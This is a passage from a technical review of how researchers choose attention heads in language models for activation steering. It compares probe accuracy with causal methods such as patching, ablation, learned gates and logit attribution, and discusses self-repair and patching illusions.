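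Removing heads one at a time shows what each does while all the others are present. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, test them together. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, leave the model's weights alone, and train all the gates at once to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} R(G_{l,h})$$

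The first term is small when the gated model gives high probability to the target text $y$ after prompt $x$. In the second term, $R$ increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them shut. Nam and colleagues keep this push weak, so that it moves a gate substantially only if the task doesn't depend on that gate.

The gates are trained twice from the same starting point, with one sign of $\lambda$ pushing them open and the other pushing them shut. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays open both times, interferes with the task if its gate stays shut both times, and is irrelevant if its gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed. Each head has only one number to train, so fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The data can be any collection of prompts and target texts, including long worked solutions to mathematics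 problems.

In four Llama 3 models, the classification predicted the results of ablation. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, removing interfering heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads barely changed it. But repeated runs often classified the same head differently. On a set of syntax problems, 68–73% of heads were classified as facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but only 1–2% in all ten. The results were more stable for mathematics, where 18–38% of heads were facilitating in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A single run therefore finds a group of heads that can do the task, but doesn't reliably rank heads by importance.

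Gating also cannot show which part of a task a head serves. A model that produces antonyms from worked examples has to infer the task and then find the right word, and heads that help with either step would count as facilitating. To separate the two kinds of head, Nam and colleagues trained gates to preserve performance when the prompt described the task in words but destroy it when the prompt gave examples. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, where accuracy fell to zero with examples but usually stayed well above zero with instructions.

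Patching and gating can work in sequence. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes a search for the heads that pick out matching items from a list. The search starts by patching heads individually, then trains a sparse on-off mask over all of them and measures the effect of the selected heads as a group. Measuring heads together is closer to steering, where an engineer usually edits dozens of heads at once.

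### Scores from the output weights

A cheaper family of scores uses the model's weights to predict how a head's contribution will move the output, without any intervention. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token, called its logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. If $r_y$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $y$, then head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes

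$$r_y \cdot W_O^{l,h}\, a_l^h$$

to the logit of $y$, ignoring normalisation. This is direct logit attribution. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use it to find heads that favour the wrong instruction, for example when a developer's system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French. Because a head averages over tokens, they can split its contribution into the part that comes from the system prompt and the part that comes from the user. They edit the heads where the user's part is larger. One pass over the prompt is enough, whereas an earlier method tried out each candidate head on a validation set.

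Direct logit attribution describes what a head contributes already. To choose heads for steering, Dutta and colleagues instead score the vector that steering would add. They wanted to make models better at mathematics, and their method, COMPASS, has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of problems, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong.
2. For each head, the researcher computes the mean-difference direction $\theta_l^h$ between right and wrong answers and the standard deviation $\sigma_l^h$ along it, as in ITI. Steering with strength 1 adds $W_O^{l,h}\sigma_l^h\theta_l^h$ to the residual stream.
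3. The researcher tallies the first token of every answer and subtracts the frequencies for wrong answers from those for right ones. The result, $\Delta p$, is positive for tokens that tend to begin right answers.
4. The score of a head is the extent to which its steering vector raises the logits of those tokens:

$$s_l^h = \big\langle W_U^\top \Delta p,\; W_O^{l,h}\sigma_l^h\theta_l^h \big\rangle$$

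Mapping the steering vector forward to the logits and comparing it with $\Delta p$ there gives the same number. Mapping $\Delta p$ back to the residual stream is more convenient, because the researcher does it once and can then score every head with a dot product.

In Llama-3.1-8B, right answers tended to begin with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. A high score therefore identifies heads that can make the model start with "To", as in "To find the total, we need to...", and so write out a short derivation instead of stating a result. That worked well in this case, but the score measures a head's effect on an opening that accompanies correct answers, not its effect on correctness.

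COMPASS is closely related to attribution patching. If $M$ is the sum of the logits weighted by $\Delta p$, then $\nabla_a M \cdot \sigma_l^h \theta_l^h$ estimates how steering the head changes $M$ through all paths in the model. The COMPASS score is the part of this estimate that comes from the direct path between the head and the output, so it excludes the head's effects through later heads and MLPs.

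This omission can be serious for heads in early layers. The heads that Todd and colleagues found by patching GPT-J were mostly in early-middle layers, and the vectors built from them lost most of their effect when inserted into late layers. The vectors seem to work by triggering later computation, so a score for the direct path would probably rank those heads low. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their score is reliable for comparing heads within a layer but not heads at different depths. They choose heads only from the layers with the largest sum of positive scores, which were the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the last two of Qwen3-4B. Steering in these layers gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on held-out problems. However, if they used the same score to pick heads in the earlier layers, the comparison may have underestimated how well steering works there.

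LocUS, by Tallini and colleagues, also takes its concept directions from the unembedding matrix, using the rows for the chosen words. It keeps the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average. The results depend heavily on which words are chosen. In a search for heads related to the sentiment of film reviews, the words that best explained one of the top heads were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which describe the topic rather than the reviewer's opinion.

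### The case for causal scores

The best argument for these methods is that they score heads by the quantity an engineer wants to change. If the goal is true answers, activation patching measures how much the probability of a true answer changes when a head's output changes. A head with a clear signal that later layers don't use would have high probe accuracy but an indirect effect near zero. GCM and COMPASS both beat ITI's probe-based choice of heads in most of the steering tests their developers ran.

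An indirect effect also has a sign. A probe can be equally accurate on a head that promotes true answers and on one that suppresses them, as long as the head's activations differ between the two classes. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) uses the sign to study puzzles in which a model can match items either by the objects they contain or by the relation between them. Patching each head of Gemma-4-26B increased the gap between the two answers for some heads and decreased it for others, which separated the heads that carried the object from those that carried the relation. Removing the three strongest relational heads hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a separate set of abstract puzzles, more than removing three random heads did.

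Finally, causal effects are concentrated in a small number of heads, which makes it easier to decide how many to select. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, a few heads accounted for nearly all of the effect, and most had a negligible one. Opiełka and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with most scores near zero and a long tail of large ones. Probe accuracy can be much less selective. In *RealControlBench*, hundreds of heads were tied.

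Still, patching doesn't measure exactly what steering does. Patching swaps in a natural value for one head at a time, whereas ITI pushes dozens of heads at once, and much further. The effects of single heads may not sum to their combined effect, and a head that responds strongly to a swap may respond differently to a large push. Among the scores in this section, only COMPASS evaluates the steering vector itself, but it leaves out most of the routes through the model. Multiplying the full gradient by the steering vector would estimate the vector's effect through every route, at least for small pushes.

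### When there are no matched pairs

The main practical objection is that causal scores need data that may not exist, usually matched pairs of prompts and a number that measures the behaviour. Nam and colleagues point out how hard such pairs are to write for mathematics. One problem in a standard collection concerns an infinite sum of cosines and another the roots of a complex equation, and no single template fits both. The alternatives to patching relax these requirements to different degrees:

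| Method | Data it needs | Passes for 1,024 heads and 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Matched prompts, output measure | 51,200 |
| Attribution patching | Matched prompts, output measure | 150 |
| Ablation, one head at a time | Prompts, output measure | 51,200 |
| Learned gates | Prompts with target texts | Several short training runs |
| Direct logit attribution | Prompts, target token | 50 |
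| COMPASS | Problems with gradable answers | 50 generated answers |

GCM partly meets the objection for open-ended behaviour, because the model writes the contrasting responses itself and their log-probabilities are the output measure. The researcher still has to find a small change to the prompt that switches the behaviour on and off, and that change may affect something else. For sycophancy, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues pair a prompt saying "I love this haiku" with one saying "I hate this haiku". Patching between these prompts finds heads that carry the user's opinion, but those heads may not control the model's tendency to defer to it.

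The log-probability of a particular response is also an imperfect measure of style. A question can be answered in verse in many ways, and a head could make verse more likely without raising the probability of the one poem in the data. Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. Once the first lines of the poem are in place, the model will probably continue in verse with or without the patch, so the score may mostly reflect the opening.

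For truthfulness, $M$ could be the difference between the log-probabilities of TruthfulQA's true and false reference answers. Matched prompts aren't essential, since Todd and colleagues patched in an average over many prompts. A researcher could replace each head's output with its average over true answers, or use the gradient to estimate the effect of adding ITI's steering vector. The labelled examples used to train the probes would be enough for both methods.

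The objection is strongest where nobody can write down a good response in advance or grade one automatically. Dutta and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example that their method cannot yet handle. A researcher could still steer each head in turn and ask human or AI judges to assess the new responses, but that would again require generating and judging text for every head, which probing avoids. There is also less evidence on how accurate the shortcuts are in these cases. Zhang and colleagues tested their corrections on tasks with short, fixed answers and leave open-ended behaviour to future work.

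## The view that neither test is sufficient alone

Ranking heads by probe accuracy or by causal effect reduces each head's role to one number. Some researchers argue that no single number can support a claim about what a head does, because the results of causal tests can conflict with each other as well as with probe results. On this view, anyone who claims that a head selects addition or represents truth needs consistent results from several tests, and should name the tests the head has passed.

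### Four tests on the same heads

The most direct evidence comes from Quirke, who ran four tests on the same heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tests used 25 prompts for each of five kinds of simple computation (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times). Some prompts within a kind called for opposite operations, such as adding hours to a time or subtracting them. Factual questions served as a further control.

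1. Necessity: Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. A head ranked highly if the fall was much larger for one kind of prompt than for any other, and the top five heads formed the selected set for that kind. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type, removing the set mainly harmed its own type.
2. Decodability: Probes on the selected sets identified the kind of prompt 76–93% of the time.
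3. Same-prompt repair: After ablating a head, Quirke restored its original output, either at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's tokens, and measured how much of the damage this undid.
4. Cross-prompt transfer: Quirke moved a head's output from a prompt that called for one operation into a matched prompt that called for another, to see whether the model would switch operations.

Qwen's clock-time prompts show how the results can diverge. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest effect on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats. The leading head was the first head of the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the effect of ablating it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens reversed only 6%. Restoring the outputs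 of all five heads at the prompt's tokens reversed 72% of their combined effect. These results would be expected if the leading head helps the model identify which operation to perform.

Quirke then patched the head's output from a prompt about adding hours into a matched prompt about subtracting them. The patch seems to have transferred the general context of the source prompt rather than the operation. It raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, but a control patch raised the log-probability of its source prompt's answer by 1.338 nats, even though its source and target prompts called for the same operation. Other candidate answers and irrelevant distractors also became more likely.

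Other heads gave similar results. In eight cases across the three models, restoring a head or set of heads at the prompt's tokens repaired at least 70% of the damage, but none of the eight passed the transfer test. Some patches did almost nothing, some lowered the source answer's probability, and some had no more effect than a control.

In an appendix, probes on random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as well as probes on the selected heads. Choosing heads by probe accuracy on this label would therefore not have found the ones whose removal mattered. The label may have been too easy, since prompts about clock times look visibly different from prompts about digit properties. Accuracy can be much lower on a more specific label. Probes on the five Mistral heads selected for comparisons identified the kind of prompt with 91% accuracy, but a probe on the leading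 head alone identified the particular comparison only 4% of the time. Part of that gap may come from reading one head instead of five.

Even with ablation, whether a head appears specific to arithmetic can depend on what the researcher measures. Ablating one late Qwen head lowered log-probabilities more for arithmetic than for anything else. But when Quirke counted wrong answers, ablation caused errors in 9.2% of arithmetic answers and up to 10% of answers to another kind of prompt.

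The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and most of its results lack confidence intervals. It is also unclear whether the test could have detected a successful transfer. Quirke ran two positive controls, both on the residual stream instead of head outputs. In the first, a function vector built from worked examples of a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The second used small transformers trained from scratch to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a compact internal state that could override the prompt. In that run, the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random push of the same size. Neither control shows that the test could detect an attention head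 in a large model carrying an operation into a prompt that asks for a different one.

Transfer is also a demanding standard. A head that fails it can still matter under ablation, as all these heads did. The result is more relevant to steering, which adds one fixed vector to many different prompts, so its effect has to carry over between them. But a steering vector usually comes from averaging many examples, which cancels the details of any one prompt, whereas Quirke moved the outputs of individual prompts. Some of the heads that failed might still respond to an averaged direction.

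### Mismatches in both directions

Quirke started with heads that mattered and found they were readable. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, looked for mismatches in either direction. They studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the others, and the model computes its answer from it. They trained the model to count up to ten small shapes, which it did without error.

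They then patched whole tokens, not individual heads, between an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape erased. In the middle layers, they moved the token for the shape present in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. Most surprisingly, this changed the model's count from one to two, even though that position already held the same shape. Yet probes on such tokens decoded the total count poorly in these layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching the tokens no longer changed the answer.

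Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still copying the count from the shapes to CLS in the middle layers. If so, the copying would overwrite a patch to CLS at that stage, while a patch to a shape's token would still affect the answer. Once the copying was finished, the shapes' tokens would still hold an accurate count, but the model would no longer use it.

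Part of the mismatch may come from the probe having the harder task. It had to name an exact number from one to ten, whereas the patch only had to change the model's count from one to two. In a test with three shapes, patching one shape's token raised the count from one to two but never to three, so the token probably carried a rough signal. A probe trained only to tell one shape from two might have found that signal. The study also covers a single small model, with patching tests on 20 pairs of images, so it shows that both kinds of mismatch can occur but not how common they are among attention heads in language models.

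Similar evidence exists for whole layers of larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes that scored 100% at every one of the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text. Interventions had by far the most concentrated effect at layer 5. The probes correctly detected the information there, but their accuracy did not distinguish that layer from the other 31. A simpler probe that used a single direction narrowed the search to the first 16 layers. In a second model, BAGEL, the information was readable at only some layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

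### Pushing along a direction and removing it

A researcher can also test the direction that a probe supplies. Steering is a sufficiency check, because it tests whether a push along the direction is enough to change the behaviour. A necessity check deletes whatever the activation $a$ contains along the direction $v$, which has length one, and tests whether the behaviour survives:

$$a \leftarrow a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

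ITI passed a sufficiency check, but its developers never deleted its directions to see whether truthful answers became rarer.

A probe can work well even when the directions it finds fail a necessity check. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that process sequences of nested brackets, where researchers can compute the correct nesting depth at every point. Probes could read the depth even on sequences unlike those in training, but deleting the directions they found barely changed the models' behaviour.

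Sufficiency checks can fail too. Quirke averaged Qwen's activations to find a direction that separated addition from subtraction inside problems such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. A probe could easily decode the operation, but adding the direction to the residual stream produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials each way, which puts the true rate below 11% with 95% confidence. The result was the same for $(a \pm b) + c$. Quirke tested only one layer of one model, and had no positive control to show that any intervention at that layer could switch the operation.

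Neither test is sufficient alone. Deleting a direction has the same weaknesses as ablating a head, because other components may compensate, or the direction may also carry unrelated information that the model uses.

A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to examine a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. The features that aligned best with the probe overlapped only about 12% with those the model used. Ablating features that met both criteria flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that aligned only with the probe and 1% for random features. Combining the probe with statistics on when features were active revealed many more causal features than the probe's weights alone. This supports using a probe as one of several sources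 of evidence, though the study concerns features within a layer, not the choice of heads.

### Backup heads and what ablation measures

Ablation can give a head a low score even when the head contributes a great deal in normal operation, because backup heads can take over its role. In the indirect-object task, for example, "name mover" heads copy the name to the output, and when researchers ablate them, backup heads start to copy it instead. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that negative heads, which normally lower the name's logit, also compensate, but through a different mechanism. They counteract the copying of names, so they lower the logit less when the name movers are gone.

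Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single heads on general text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE), which is the amount its own contribution adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, so ablation makes the head look less than half as important as its direct effect implies.

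The compensation occurred in models of several families and sizes, especially for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. So no fixed correction can recover a head's normal contribution from its ablation score. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

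The same problem makes causal scores disagree. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compared ablation with a score based on the unembedding matrix and found the two measures of importance much less correlated than one would expect. Ranking heads by direct logit attribution may therefore select different heads than ranking them by ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the other components do not switch on in response to the damage. Many of them oppose the head or neuron all along, and ablation merely takes away what they were opposing. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer follows an approximately straight line:

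$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier component's signal. It equals 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the signal is absent, and −1 when the signal takes its value from a matched prompt with the opposite answer. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which opposes the answer less as the signal weakens.

Ahmad and colleagues found that, in four models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded to the strength of the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had picked the directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for the whole model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the indirect-object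 task were also counterweights.

Setting an output to zero has a further problem on this account. Suppose a component outputs 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the neutral value is 2. Zero lies beyond the value for false statements, so zeroing the component on a true statement reverses the signal at twice its normal strength ($\lambda = -2$). The effective size of the ablation therefore depends on the data, and zeroing may disturb one component far more than another. Replacing the output with its average is closer to neutral overall but can still be far off for individual prompts.

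Ablation correctly measures how removing a head changes the answer, including any compensation, but it is a mistake to treat that number as the head's contribution in normal use. Counterweights could also affect steering. If the straight line continues beyond $\lambda = 1$, which Ahmad and colleagues did not test, pushing a signal above its normal strength would increase the opposing response and weaken the steering effect. Their evidence so far comes from true-or-false verdicts read at a single token and from the indirect-object task.

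### Patches that open a new route

Patching can have the opposite fault and give credit to a component that plays no part in the behaviour. The risk arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. To patch direction $v$ from run $A$ into run $B$, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$a_B \leftarrow a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

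*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The third number carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

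We now patch along a direction that combines the first two numbers, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input of 3 into an input of 1. The hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The patch succeeds perfectly, as if $v$ carried the input, but it does so by turning a difference in the first number, which is unread, into a change in the second number, which the network never uses in normal operation.

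A similar effect occurred in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer to control which of two names the model favoured. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP layer increased that preference by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. This part can't affect the answer by itself, so removing it should make little difference if the direction is genuine, but the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

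Ahmad and colleagues note that a published reply disputes this interpretation. One reason for doubt is in the original paper, which shows that the labels in the tiny network depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the hidden activations makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the input. Makelov and colleagues answer that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from separate parts of the model.

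For attention heads, the risk depends on the type of patch. Most of the methods in the previous section patch a head's entire output, which replaces every number at once and so doesn't separate the part that varies from the part that has an effect. Patching a single direction carries some risk, but less in heads than in MLPs. GPT-2's MLP matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. A head's output matrix in LLaMA-7B maps 128 numbers to 4,096 and normally has no such dimensions, although some of what the head writes may still have no effect on later layers.

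Trained edits call for the most caution, because training rewards any edit that changes the answer, however it does so. This may help explain why Wang and Veitch could train successful edits at random heads. Makelov and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for earlier work on factual knowledge, in which edits succeeded in layers where patching had found no sign of the fact.

### Ranking heads singly and choosing them together

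Even accurate scores for single heads may not identify the best set. Suppose two heads supply the same signal and a third supplies a weaker but different one. The first two would rank highest by individual effect, although combining one of them with the third would work better. Two heads that work only in combination could both rank near the bottom.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They swapped the attention weights of selected heads between prompts that differed in a pronoun, "she" or "he", and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations. They compared three ways of choosing a set:

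- ranking heads by their single effects and taking the top ones
- greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever head most improves the current set
- a method of their own, which gives every head an adjustable gate and trains all the gates together

Across seven models, two datasets and four set sizes, the trained gates beat the ranking by single effects in 55 of 56 comparisons. In the five GPT-2 family models, the advantage was only about 1–6% when the methods chose a tenth of the heads and 4–14% when they chose two-fifths. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the top tenth by single effects scored 0.279 on one dataset, compared with 0.322 for the best of 1,000 random sets and 0.752 for the trained gates. On the other dataset, adding more top-ranked heads made the result steadily worse.

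ITI steers about 5% of LLaMA-7B's heads. A single ranking would lose little there if the GPT-2 pattern held, but the Llama result suggests that this is not safe to assume. Of the alternatives, greedy search is slow and the trained gates require some tuning. For one dataset on GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, greedy search took almost six hours, the single ranking took under three minutes, and the gates took about a minute and a half.

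### The reply from the causal side

Defenders of causal selection can accept these problems and still reject probe accuracy. Researchers found backup heads, counterweights and interactions by intervening, and further interventions can correct for them. Probe accuracy has no comparable remedy. It also scores heads one at a time, and it cannot detect compensation because probing does not change the model. In Quirke's tests, it did not distinguish the selected heads from random ones.

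*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a better intervention. The researchers wanted most heads in Qwen3-1.7B to use a form of attention that takes less compute, keeping full attention only where it was needed to retrieve facts from long texts. While patching a head, they froze the outputs of later attention layers so that backup heads could not respond. They then traced which earlier heads fed the important ones. Keeping full attention in the quarter of heads chosen this way gave 98.7% accuracy at retrieving a single item, compared with 85.6% when every layer kept it in a fixed quarter of its heads. On texts longer than the original model was built for, the figures were 81.7% and 62.6%.

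A score measured with later heads frozen may overstate what steering a head will achieve, because later heads can respond when an engineer steers the model. HydraHead's experiments also don't include heads chosen by probes.

Another improvement is to require that a set of heads pass two causal tests. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts with varying numbers of two symbols and looked for heads that made the model's answer depend on the counts. Their method scores each candidate set by how much of this dependence disappears when the heads are ablated and how much of it patching them reproduces. In all four arrangements of the symbols, the method found sets with better combined scores than those chosen by ranking heads on single-head patching.

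Ablation and patching ranked the two methods differently in one arrangement. Ablating the heads chosen by a simpler baseline removed 70% of the effect, and patching them reproduced 65%. For the combined method, the figures were 66% and 76%. There may be no set of heads that is best by every causal measure, in which case a researcher has to decide which measure matters for the task.

The heads also had some influence beyond the artificial prompts. Li, Khargonekar and Shen ablated eight heads, chosen using only symbols, while the model judged which of two claims had more reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the new task.

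These results strengthen the case for causal selection, but they don't show what the heads contribute. Li, Khargonekar and Shen acknowledge that their eight heads might weigh the evidence or only help to write "yes" or "no", since ablation would lower accuracy either way. Showing that the heads weigh evidence would require further tests, such as patching between prompts with the same answer but different evidence.

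## Why information can be readable in a head and unused by the model

A probe measures how well a head's output separates two classes. The effect of steering that head also depends on how later layers respond to its output, and the probe's training data contain no information about that response. A short calculation shows how probe accuracy and steering effect can diverge.

### Separation and gain

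Let $M$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of "round" minus the logit of "flat". Let $g$ be the gradient of $M$ with respect to the residual stream, taken where the head adds its contribution, so that it includes effects through all later components. Since steering adds $\alpha W_O v$ to the stream, to first order

$$\Delta M \approx \alpha\, g^\top W_O v$$

The factor $k = g^\top W_O v$ is the head's downstream gain along $v$. Attribution patching uses the same gradient but multiplies it by the difference in activations between two runs instead of a steering vector.

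For probe accuracy, suppose the two classes are equally common and the head's outputs for each follow a bell curve with the same noise, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best linear probe then scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{2}\right), \qquad D = \sqrt{(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $D$ is the distance between the class averages in units of noise. Neither $g$ nor $W_O$ appears. A developer could retrain every later layer to ignore the head, and its probe accuracy would stay the same.

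Take two heads whose outputs are single numbers with a noise of one unit:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | +3 and −3 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Probe accuracy | 99.9% | 69% |
| Downstream gain (logits per unit) | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of switching class | 0 logits | 2 logits |

Switching the class moves head A's output by six units, which has no effect on the answer. It moves head B's output by only one unit, but that adds two logits and multiplies the odds of "round" over "flat" by about 7.4. Ranking by accuracy still puts A first, so a method that steered only the most accurate head would choose A, and raising $\alpha$ would not help as long as the first-order formula holds.

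A model can rely on a head as noisy as B because the noise partly cancels when later layers add up many heads. The sum of 36 independent heads like B separates the classes as well as head A does, because the distance between the class averages grows 36-fold while the noise grows only sixfold.

The rankings can reverse even if head A's gain isn't zero. For heads like these, switching the class changes $M$ by $D \sigma k$, where $\sigma$ is the noise. A has six times the separation of B, so B has the larger effect whenever A's gain is below a third of a logit per unit. In general, probe accuracy is a fair guide to causal effect only when $\sigma k$ varies little between heads compared with $D$.

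Tiwari and colleagues compared approximate measures of what a probe can read and what the model uses in Gemma-2-9B. Only 12% of the 100 features most aligned with a truth probe were also among the 100 with the largest gradients, though this was about twenty times the overlap expected by chance. Over all features, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.10. Alignment with the probe therefore gave a little information about the gradient.

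The formula also clarifies the reasoning behind ITI, which was meant to bring out truths that were readable in LLaMA-7B but missing from its answers. One possible reason for such a gap is that the gain along the truth directions is near zero, in which case pushing along them is futile. Another is that the gain is substantial but a stronger signal, perhaps for the popular misconception, outweighs the truth, in which case a push can change the answer. Probe accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two cases. ITI's success suggests that at least some of its 48 heads were in the second, although its pushes were large enough that the gain in normal operation may not apply.

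### Whether the probe does the work itself

Before researchers studied downstream use, they noticed that a probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned from its own training data, since a probe is a trained classifier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

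A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on parts of speech was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of words.

The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes use it as a shortcut. The linear probe reached 96.3% even when they replaced the trained recurrent layers above ELMo's word embeddings with untrained ones. Differences of a point or less between locations, which can decide whether a head is among the top 48, may therefore have little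 to do with how well each location represents the property.

Two papers criticise the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language, because a word such as "love" always has the same label in the control but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite.

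A control is more informative if it targets a shortcut that the probe could plausibly use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. At the layers studied most closely, all 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

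Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probing. But a probe on head A could be perfectly selective even though the head's gain is zero. Selectivity helps establish that the information is in the model, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

### Information that a model holds without needing it

One way to investigate whether a model uses the information a probe can read is to train it on a task for which a property is useless and see whether the property is readable anyway. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They selected about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equally large sample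 of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both sets of encoders for tense using new sentences.

The probes did almost equally well. For the simplest encoder, accuracy was 82.2% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.4% after training on mixed ones. Across four encoders and three properties (tense, whether the subject was singular, and whether the object was singular), accuracy ranged from about 72% to 83% in both conditions.

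Much of the information came from word embeddings trained in advance on other text. With random initial embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to roughly 60–64%, still above the 50% expected from guessing and still similar in both conditions. In an artificial version of the task, strings contained a randomly inserted irrelevant letter, which probes could detect well above chance.

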